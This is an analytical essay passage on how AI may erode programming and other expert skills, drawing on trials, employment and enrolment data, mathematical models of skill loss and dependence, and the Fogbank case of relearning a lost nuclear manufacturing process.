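The fear that employers strip work of its skill is older than AI. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued that managers deliberately separate the planning of work from its execution, because a craftsman who decides how to make a part is expensive and hard to control. If an office does the planning, cheaper workers can carry out the steps. One of his examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, which follows coded instructions, so its operator needs only a fraction of a machinist's knowledge. He saw the same division in computing, where employers had split the work among systems analysts, programmers and machine operators.

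The usual reply is that technology also creates skilled work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) points out that accounting software moved professionals from raw calculation to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the computer revolution eventually brought strong growth in jobs and real wages, although some workers gained much more than others.

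Both sides can be right, because the machinist who lost a craft was often not the person who learned to program the machine. But new skills help people return to working without a tool only if those skills include the old ones. In Braverman's factory, the knowledge of how to make a part moved from the machinist to someone in an office. If AI both plans and writes a program, the knowledge of how to build it may not pass to anyone.

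### What 52 programmers learned from a new task

Shen and Tamkin, at the AI company Anthropic, ran a randomised trial to test whether programmers still learn when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

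The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap in the paper itself is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. It was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

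Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted almost everyone in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
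| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who used AI in the first three ways scored about as well as those without it, or better. The two who did best began the same way as those who handed over everything, so a manager who saw only the finished code could not have told them apart. But the groups are tiny. Participants also chose how to use the AI, as in the fractions experiment, so those who asked about concepts may have been more able to begin with.

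InfoQ (2026) reports an objection from the writer Tom Smykowski, who says the trial measured how people learn something new to them, not how AI affects programmers in general. He is right about what it measured. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and nobody tested whether they forgot anything. But the supply of experts depends on how well beginners learn, and almost everything is new to them. A better objection is that the trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards. Someone who learns little about Trio today may learn it next month when the program breaks, unless they can hand the fault back to the AI.

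The researchers also had trouble stopping participants from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers could be sure that the comparison group was working unaided only after they switched to another recruitment platform and recorded people's screens. Anyone planning a withdrawal test for programmers will face the same difficulty.

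If never-skilling is occurring across a profession, people who entered after AI should differ from those who entered before it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people acquire elite skills, finds that newer cohorts practise in a different style from older ones. Its tests indicate that the shift came with the newcomers rather than from established users taking up AI. The tests do not establish that AI caused the shift, and the new style is not necessarily worse.

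### Fewer beginners get hired

Beginners can learn on the job only if someone employs them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many tasks a language model could help with, then tracked employment in each age group from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% below in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people,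 not because they dismissed more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this, and they test several rival explanations, including rising interest rates. American rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. But the occupations most exposed to AI are, on the whole, less sensitive to interest rates than others such as construction. After adjusting for that sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. This evidence is fairly persuasive, although the sensitivity figures date from before 2020 and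 may not reflect how the latest rise affected office work.

Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. This could be because the pandemic damaged students' education or some other shock hit graduate jobs. But the adjustment could also hide a real effect of AI, because language models are best at reproducing what people learn from textbooks. The researchers therefore treat the two figures as a range.

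The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. Elsewhere, part of the discrepancy comes from changes in how the government weights its survey.

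For programmers, it is even harder to tell how much AI contributed. A newsletter by Yesha Sivan cites a figure from the study's first version, a 20% fall in the employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 between October 2022 and July 2025. However, job adverts for developers on Indeed had peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Companies had hired heavily as activity moved online during the pandemic, and a change in tax law in 2022 made software development more expensive. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors themselves attribute the fall for young developers to various factors. When they allow for each firm's overall hiring, the decline in exposed occupations becomes significant only in 2024, which suggests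 that something other than AI caused at least part of the earlier fall. The wider gap, however, barely changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners, but nobody knows by how much. Whatever the cause, a person who never gets a first programming job is missing from the profession. But the cause affects how long the shortage will last. Hiring that fell because of interest rates or a pandemic boom should recover, while hiring that fell because AI does beginners' work may not.

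### Fewer students

Fewer students are choosing computer science. Enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges in autumn 2026, by 12.3% at two-year colleges and by 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment hardly changed, and enrolment in health degrees grew. This was the second year of decline. In autumn 2025, the Clearinghouse found falls of 3.6% to 14%, depending on the type of institution and level of study.

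The 2026 figures are preliminary and come from about 46% of institutions, with the final count due in January (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). AI is only one of the likely causes of the decline. Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse told reporters that the earlier decline came partly from a drop in international students and partly from students' expectations about AI (Michigan Public, 2026). New limits on loans to graduate students also took effect in 2026, but Holsapple says the data cannot yet show whether they made a difference.

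The fall follows a boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, computer science grew from 291 undergraduates in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555, still almost twice as many as ten years earlier (MarketWatch, 2026). Many of those who stayed away chose other technical subjects, and the National Student Clearinghouse says students are moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related programmes. Some of them may end up writing software anyway. At Carleton College in Minnesota, though, 73 students in the current final year are majoring in computer science, compared with 34 in the year below.

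Some of this may be the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but students might equally be responding to the current job market. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1%, which partly reflects how many people enrolled during the boom.

### A shortage that takes ten years to appear

A fall in the number of people entering the profession is easy to miss. Suppose a country has 100,000 senior software engineers. Each takes ten years to train and then works at that level for 30 years. If the numbers are steady, about 3,333 seniors leave each year, the same number of newly trained people replace them, and about 33,333 more are in training.

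Now suppose that the number of people starting their training halves today, to 1,667 a year. For ten years, nothing happens to the number of seniors, because everyone who will reach that level has already started. In year ten the country notices that it has few trainees and restores entry to 3,333. But those people will not be ready until year twenty, and until then only 1,667 new seniors arrive each year. If one in thirty seniors leaves every year, whatever their age, the number remaining in year twenty is:

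50,000 + 50,000 × e^(−10/30) ≈ 86,000

The first 50,000 is the size the profession would eventually settle at if entry stayed halved. The second term is the surplus above that level, which shrinks by about a thirtieth a year for ten years. If the seniors' ages are spread evenly instead, 3,333 retire each year and about 83,000 remain after ten years.

| Year | Seniors, if one in thirty leaves each year | Seniors, if ages are evenly spread |
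|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 86,000 | 83,000 |
| 40 | 93,000 | 83,000 |
| 50 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Ten years of low entry therefore leave a gap that lasts for decades, even though the country completely reversed its mistake. If ages are evenly spread, the gap does not begin to close until year 40, when the first of the small cohorts retires.

This is slow recovery rather than hysteresis, because the number returns to 100,000. It might not if seniors' capacity to teach were limited. The example starts with one trainee for every three seniors. If seniors can't teach more than that, a smaller group of seniors can train only enough people to replace itself, and the profession stays smaller even after young people want to join it again.

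Halving entry is a much larger drop than any in the American figures. If entry fell by 19% for ten years, the same calculation would give about 95,000 seniors in year twenty. The example also leaves out immigration, people who change careers and the possibility that AI shortens training, as it seems to have done in the call centre. But it assumes that everyone who completes ten years of training becomes an expert. If many of them learned as little as the people who had AI write all their code, the shortage of experts would be larger than the shortage of staff, and a headcount would not show the difference.

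*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how companies could cause such a shortage unintentionally. AI produces convincing output, so managers conclude that it has replaced the ability behind that output and hire fewer beginners. Meanwhile, the harm from losing apprentices and undocumented knowledge builds up unnoticed. The paper brings together other people's findings and does not measure the effect. It relies partly on a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down by 19%, a result that no longer holds for newer models. The argument about hiring still holds, because better output would make managers even more confident that they can do without beginners.

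### Who checks the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Developers produced an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

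Somebody then has to decide whether each change is good enough. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total number of changes tripled, the number with a human comment probably still rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no human had reviewed rose about ninefold. The pattern is not universal. In open-source AI projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people still review about 80% of the changes that show no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes is typically about eight points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes that gap.

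Code quality at He's company did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say that such measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. The measures also depend on somebody noticing problems, so a low rate of reversals could mean either that the code is good or that fewer people understand it well enough to object.

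Review also teaches, because beginners learn from senior colleagues' comments and seniors learn how the rest of the system works. Neither learns anything from a silent approval. The typical reviewer at the firm kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. The firm could therefore be producing more software and fewer future reviewers, although nobody tested what its junior developers had learned.

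### If AI can do the senior work too

All of this matters much less if AI also takes over senior engineers' work. A country that will need only 50,000 seniors in twenty years would be right to train fewer people, and the falling numbers in the table would be a sensible adjustment. There is some evidence for this objection from He's company, which handed much of its code review, a senior task, to AI without a visible rise in reversals.

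Other evidence suggests that employers still want experienced people. Their employment in occupations exposed to AI has held up, and a study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases but by only a statistically insignificant 12% in those begun before 2022. Old code reflects many decisions that nobody wrote down, so knowing its history may still matter a lot. But the older codebases also use older technology, which might explain the difference. The study's data end in April 2026, so better models may already have narrowed the gap.

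Even if AI does nearly all the work, people still have to decide whether to trust it. They may need to judge a security failure that the AI reviewer missed, or a dispute in which the company that sells the AI has an interest in the answer. A second AI system can help, but if both systems miss the same kinds of errors, their agreement is weak evidence. A society could probably manage with far fewer people making these judgments than it has engineers today, but they would have to be very good. It is easier to find a few thousand excellent people among 50,000 apprentices than among 5,000.

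Nobody yet knows whether people can learn to judge code without years of writing it. The gap in the Anthropic trial was largest in diagnosing errors, the skill a judge needs most. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the Finnish accountants, expects that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). But perhaps training could begin with finding faults in AI-written programs, much as medical students study old X-rays. The three patterns of use that preserved learning in the trial give some grounds for hope. New kinds of entry-level jobs are also appearing. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a computer science graduate who sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff. Braverman's critics would expect new work of this sort, though the job may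 not teach him to find a fault in a large program.

Nobody can say with confidence how many senior engineers a country will need in 2046. If it trains too many, people will have spent years preparing for jobs that no longer exist, a real loss that falls mostly on them. A shortage would take ten years to correct, and in the meantime the country may have to accept code that hardly anyone can check. This is a good reason to keep more beginners in training than current demand justifies.

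The difficulty is deciding who should pay to train beginners. A company that trains one pays for years, and a competitor can then hire the engineer. A student who chooses computer science to help maintain society's supply of experts bears the risk of unemployment alone. Airlines must all train their pilots, but no regulator requires software companies to take on apprentices, so each software company can save money by leaving the training to others.

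## Mathematical models of skill loss and AI adoption

If every software company leaves the training of beginners to others, far fewer people may be able to work without AI. Whether their number would recover depends on how quickly people relearn and whether they have a reason to, and no experiment has run long enough to measure either. In 2026 several physicists, engineers and economists tried to predict the outcome with mathematical models. Most of their models contain a point beyond which society stays dependent on AI, but that point often follows from an assumption about relearning for which they offer little evidence.

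### Why nobody goes first

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, imagine a population in which each person does a task either unaided or with AI. Skill, s, runs from 0 to 1. In their worked example, someone who works unaided earns s, and someone who uses AI earns

b − cx

Here x is the share of people using AI, b is what AI-assisted work would be worth if hardly anyone else used AI, and c is how much of that value disappears when everybody does, because their work becomes alike. Practice raises skill and AI use lowers it:

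ds/dt = r(1 − s) for someone working unaided

ds/dt = −rs for someone using AI

From time to time, each person looks at someone else and tends to copy whoever earns more. In a large population where people change their minds often, this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − cx − s) + m(1 − 2x)

where s is now the average skill. The bracket b − cx − s is AI's advantage over unaided work, and the last term covers people who switch at random, at a small rate m.

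In the example, c is 0.25 and m is 0.002. If AI use holds steady at x, average skill settles at 1 − x, so AI's advantage is b − 1 + 0.75x. This advantage grows as more people use AI, because the loss of skill outweighs the loss of originality.

If AI slowly improves, at most about 5% of people use it until b reaches about 0.925. Just past that point, adoption jumps to 99.7% and average skill falls from 0.95 to almost zero. If AI then slowly becomes worse or more expensive, nearly everyone keeps using it until b drops below about 0.325. A hysteretic lake follows the same kind of loop.

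At b = 0.6, either state can last. People earn about 0.99 in the skilled state but 0.35 in the dependent one, because everyone's work there is alike. They still don't give up AI, because anyone who does starts with almost no skill, earns almost nothing at first and attracts no imitators.

In this model, though, everyone who works unaided regains skill, and regaining half takes as long as losing half. The lock-in comes from incentives, so a temporary ban could break it. If a government bans AI just long enough for people to regain half their skill, the equations give average earnings of 0.28 during the ban, compared with 0.35 before it. After the ban, fewer than 2% of people take up AI again, even though it is as good as before, and earnings climb towards 1.

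The people in the model also never plan ahead. Someone who foresaw the effect of practice would give up AI without a ban, because they would earn more than AI users before regaining even half their skill. Real people do invest in training, although many can't afford a period of low earnings or would need an employer's permission.

The loop also shrinks when Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill instead of using the average. People who work unaided have been practising, so they are better than average and have less reason to switch to AI. In simulations where skills change about as fast as habits, adoption jumps at about 0.96 and falls back at about 0.79. The loop disappears if habits last long enough, for example around eight months when an unpractised skill halves in two months. The population then tends to divide into experts and people who can do very little without AI.

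Lambiotte extended this model and found that people's return to unaided work depends on how fast they relearn skills, not how fast they lose them. A temporary advantage can also lock a population into using AI, so a few years of low prices might leave people relying on it after prices rise again.

In both models, the best unaided work has a value of 1. When AI's value already exceeds 1, people would adopt it even if they never lost any skill. Lock-in then becomes a problem only if AI's value later falls, perhaps because someone discovers a serious fault.

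### A threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim, that the loss is close to permanent. Their model follows average human skill, H, and the share of tasks that people hand to AI, D:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they keep, and learn faster if they already have some skill. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets them start learning with no skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate to AI. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill and when others are delegating.

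Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and occasional AI failures. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85. They then compared AI's test scores with those of human experts and calculated that GPT-4 had reached the threshold in March 2023.

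That figure depends on where the simulation starts. Everyone begins with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI with a K of 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. When Park and colleagues instead started the equations from a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stayed close to 1 for every K below 1. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

They also report that when K is 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill, a relative increase from 0.159 to 0.305. People would have to do 40% of tasks unaided to end up with more than half of full skill.

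The first equation alone gives an even worse result than the simulation. With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05 and β = 0.03) and 80% of tasks delegated, skill falls below 1%. Skill remains substantial only if people keep more than 37.5% of the tasks. The simulation probably gives a better result because it assumes AI can take over only 70% of tasks. A regulator could not safely rely on the 20% figure from this model.

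### How long relearning takes

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They estimate that people starting from zero skill, with all AI removed, need about 2,000 time units to regain half. This recovery time is 1/(αε), or 100/α.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With D at zero, it becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

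and integrating from H = 0 to H = 1/2 gives

t = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / (α(1 + ε)) ≈ 4.6/α

or about 92 time units. The estimate of 2,000 treats the slow start as though it lasted throughout. At zero skill, people do learn very slowly, but their speed has already nearly doubled by the time H reaches 0.01. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is what the equation yields if people start from a skill of about 0.01.

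Recovery takes only slightly longer than the loss. At the baseline rates, complete delegation reduces skill from 1 to 0.01 in 154 time units, and practice restores it to 0.99 in 168. A society that lost this much of a skill over ten years would therefore regain it in about eleven. If ε is zero, recovery is impossible only when skill is exactly zero. Starting from one-millionth of full skill, reaching half would take 276 units.

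People in this model stay dependent on AI because they keep delegating to it. As long as AI is available, the dependent state is stable whatever the AI's ability, K. Even if K fell to zero and the AI could do nothing, people would keep handing it their work because everyone else did. Real people seem unlikely to do this for long. As in Frigerio's model, people could relearn their skills but don't, for a reason that would disappear if enough of them stopped delegating at once.

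### Where the rates come from

Park and colleagues estimated β, the rate of forgetting, by converting several published results into rates. They acknowledge that because each rate comes from a single observation, the model is bound to fit that observation.

The estimate that doctors lose 2% of their skill a week comes from the Polish colonoscopy study and treats the whole disputed drop as lost skill. At that rate, detection would fall from 28% to about 10% in a year, whereas the Japanese hospital saw no decline in three years. The estimate of forgetting comes from the Turkish pupils' exam results, although those pupils had mostly learned less than the control group in the first place.

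The estimated 38% fall in pilots' skill comes from a finding that 38% failed certain simulator tasks. But a failure rate doesn't measure how much skill was lost. If every pilot became 5% worse and the pass mark lay just below their old standard, all of them might fail, and this method would record a loss of 100%. The estimated 30% decline in navigation is based on a correlation between satellite navigation and poorer spatial memory, although a correlation alone can't show how large a decline is.

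Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They treat each country's internet use as its rate of delegation and report that the model explains 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters. But internet use is a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils hand to a machine, and many other things changed in schools over those years. Park and colleagues concede that the data cannot establish a cause.

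The fit is also less impressive than it looks. Straight lines and exponential curves fit the data better, but Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it does best on the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. Their model gets 521, against 541 for straight lines and 547 for exponential curves (lower is better). However, some countries score far above others throughout, and the equation needs a starting level for each country, which the count of three parameters apparently leaves out. Counting 15 starting levels as parameters would add about 69 points and put their model last.

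The rates in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* have even weaker support. Its model assumes that an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks by 8% a year under full delegation and by another 9% if the capacity goes unused. To support the 9%, the paper cites monthly losses of 10–20% in cognitive skill, a figure it attributes to an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Judging by its title, that article found no decay, and short-term memory lasts only seconds. The paper's source for losses when staff leave is *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*, which seems unlikely to contain such a measurement.

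The paper also converts a monthly skill loss of 10–20% to an annual loss of 8–12%, when it actually compounds to 72–93%. More importantly, its equation has no term for learning, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. The paper reports that skill loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, but the equation makes any loss irreversible from the start.

### Whether people stay stuck after AI is gone

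Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, present a theorem that hysteresis requires something like skill loss. They model investment firms that choose between AI and human analysts. The theorem makes four assumptions: AI systems share some of their errors; trading affects prices, which feed back into the values that AI predicts; firms gain more from AI when others use it; and nothing that affects firms' profits, such as analysts' skill, wears out over time. The market's state then depends only on present conditions, so there is no hysteresis. Hysteresis appears once analysts lose skill while their firms rely on AI. Meng and Chen add that reorganisation or the loss of institutional knowledge would have the same effect.

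The theorem is hard to reconcile with an earlier result in the same paper. Without skill loss, if fund managers face moderate pressure to follow the crowd, the market has two stable states, one with few AI users and one dominated by AI. If the pressure rises until everyone uses AI and then eases to a moderate level, the market should stay dominated by AI because that state is still stable, which would be hysteresis without skill loss. The theorem therefore seems to hold only under a further assumption, presumably that only one stable state exists. Firms can get stuck with a technology simply because their rivals use it, and skill loss then makes it harder to leave.

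Two models by Balaraju Battu give opposite answers about recovery. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, AI that proposes a solution before people have tried their own ideas narrows the range of approaches they later consider. The same amount of help after a period of independent work does less harm, as long as people discover new approaches faster than the narrowing wears off. Once the AI is gone, the narrowing shrinks by a constant fraction each month, so if half of it disappears in the first month, an eighth is left after three. The paper says explicitly that this is not hysteresis.

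Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, presents the other model. Here z is the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, and u is how much people explore and experiment for themselves. In the worked example,

dz/dt = 4uz²(1 − z) − (1 − u)z

Without AI, u is 0.85, and capacity recovers if it is above about 4.6% of its maximum but declines to zero if it is below. This threshold exists because the z² term makes relearning slow down much faster than capacity declines. Battu justifies this by arguing that people need mentors, established routines and institutional memory to rebuild a weak capability. This is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of it.

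The main difference between these models is how fast people relearn when they have almost nothing left.

| Model | Relearning speed at 1% of full skill, compared with 50% | If people give up AI after a very deep loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | About twice as fast | Skill returns |
| Park and colleagues | 8% as fast | Skill returns after a slow start |
| Battu, *Automation* | 0.08% as fast | Capacity keeps falling unless someone rebuilds it |
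| *Policy myopia* | No relearning | Capacity never returns |

Researchers could find out which row is closest to reality by retraining people who have lost different amounts of a skill and comparing how quickly they improve. None of the four papers does this, so their predictions about permanence are mostly guesses about how the speed of relearning depends on the amount of skill lost.

### Teachers, newcomers and AI tutors

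None of these models represents teachers as separate people. In Frigerio's model, a novice learns as quickly in a country without experts as in one full of them. AccComp's accountants, by contrast, relied on courses and the vendor's specialists. Battu's z² is a rough substitute for teachers, but it depends on average skill, which doesn't show how skill is distributed. An average of 1% could mean that one person in a hundred is fully skilled or that everyone remembers a hundredth of the work. Only in the first case can anyone still teach the whole job. The divided population that Frigerio and colleagues warn about may be unfair, but it keeps some teachers.

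Suppose each expert can train one other person every five years, and nobody retires. A country that needs 10,000 experts would have them in about 17 years if it started with 1,000, and in about 33 years if it started with 100. If it started with none, people would first have to work the skill out again from records or by experiment. The threshold in this example is the day the last expert stops work, however good AI is at the time.

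The models also make unrealistic assumptions about newcomers. Nobody retires in Frigerio's model. In some of Park's simulations, 2% of people leave at each step, and their replacements arrive with the average skill of everyone already there. Park and colleagues also tried giving all newcomers a skill of 0.5, which slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Real newcomers start without the skill, so a profession can lose it just because they never learn it ("never-skilling").

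Newcomers may also become dependent more easily. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models a single person who relies on a tool more as their own competence falls. With the paper's chosen settings, someone who has never learned the task becomes dependent once the tool's availability, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds about 0.38, while the threshold for a well-trained person is about 0.87. At an availability of 0.6, a workplace would have competent veterans and dependent recruits. The exact figures mean little, but it makes sense that people who learn a job before getting the tool are better protected from dependence.

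AI could also help people relearn. In Lambiotte's model, people return to unaided work only when AI is worth less than about 0.32 of an expert's work. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to about 0.49. Battu's second model likewise predicts that AI can build capacity if it encourages people to explore, for example by offering competing explanations that they have to evaluate. No one knows whether real AI tutors can double the speed of relearning. The call-centre staff seem to have learned from AI, but the Turkish pupils' AI tutor did not improve their exam results.

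Krakauer adds the condition that people can rebuild a skill from a tool only if they can follow how the tool works. In his model, even an expert navigator who hands route-finding to a satellite device loses spatial memory, because the device does not show how it finds the route and the navigator cannot learn from it. An AI tutor would have to show its method in a form a person can reproduce, which may be impossible when the method is too large for anyone to hold in their head.

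Relearning a skill from an AI tutor is also a form of reliance on AI, and whether that matters depends on why people are giving up AI. An insurance office that drops a faulty claims system can retrain its staff with a different AI. A country cut off by a foreign supplier would lose the tutor along with the tool, unless it had kept a copy that runs on its own computers. A copy would not help people who have stopped trusting AI, because somebody has to check that the tutor teaches the work correctly, and that takes the skill they have lost. If AI tutors had also replaced human teachers, few people would still know how to teach. Keeping some experts who both practise and teach would guard against all of these problems, since they could check the tutor and take over from it if needed.

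## Nuclear weapons production: rebuilding knowledge an institution had lost

The mathematical models differ most on how fast people relearn a skill that has almost vanished. Workers at American nuclear weapons factories have had to relearn such skills. Several of the factories stopped work in or after 1989, most of the people who ran them retired or moved on, and years later the government wanted the same products again. Institutional memory, a slow variable, had declined. But the number of working warheads, the fast variable, stayed in the thousands, so for about a decade nothing seemed to be missing.

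### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave tacit knowledge its name. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall, but few could state that rule, and someone who had only read it would still fall off.

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories. In the early 1970s he followed research groups that were trying to build a new type of laser from published descriptions. None succeeded from the papers alone. The groups that succeeded had spent time with people who had already built one, though this contact was sometimes not enough. He later studied a measurement on sapphire crystals that Western groups took about 20 years to repeat after Russian physicists had made it.

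In his 2001 paper on the sapphire case, Collins gave several reasons why people fail to pass on knowledge. They keep secrets, leave out steps they don't realise a newcomer needs, or can demonstrate a technique but not describe it. Sometimes nobody knows that a step matters. The expert does it out of habit, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Collins called this unrecognised knowledge. An organisation can't write it down or recover it by interviewing experts before they retire.

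### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995 the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons, despite the common view that it can't, because building them takes practical skills that might die out. They set out the full case in the *American Journal of Sociology* the same year. Weapons designers had told them that newcomers needed years beside experienced colleagues before anyone could trust their judgement. Britain took more than five years to build its first bomb, although some of its scientists had worked on the American wartime project, which took about three. If every country stopped designing and building nuclear weapons and trained no successors, a government that later wanted them would have to reinvent much of the craft.

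The British example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Britain also had far less money and industry to put into the job. Another objection is that anyone starting again would know that the weapons are possible, which nobody knew for certain in 1942. Computers and ordinary industry also now hold some of the knowledge that once existed only in people's heads, and a crude weapon takes less judgement than a refined one. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted part of this and claimed only that the weapons would be uninvented in a qualified sense.

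They also expected skills to fade even if only testing were banned. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, but its laboratories kept practising through computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments, and in the 2000s they planned a new warhead without any nuclear test. It is hard to know whether designers' judgement has survived this change, because the most direct check would be a nuclear test.

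Supporters of disarmament would welcome the loss of weapons knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that could make disarmament permanent, along with dismantling the institutions and materials that sustain a weapons programme and creating new forms of governance. He is right not to rely on forgetting alone, because the United States has recovered a weapons skill that it had almost completely lost.

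### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 to last decades longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated the programme's problems.

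According to GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), the NNSA recognised at the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. Staff had kept few records of how they made it in the 1980s, and almost everyone with expertise had retired or left. The factory was also gone, and only a pilot plant that had produced small quantities for tests remained.

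The agency had a sensible plan. It would open a new factory at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and the agency would consider developing a substitute.

The factory opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the people building it were out of practice as well. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and the NNSA imposed stricter safety rules late in the project. The manager of the W76 programme, who needed the factory most urgently, had no authority over its construction.

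Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After it resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less pilot work than planned. The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000 because the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests, and simulations could not yet show that a substitute would behave identically. The NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

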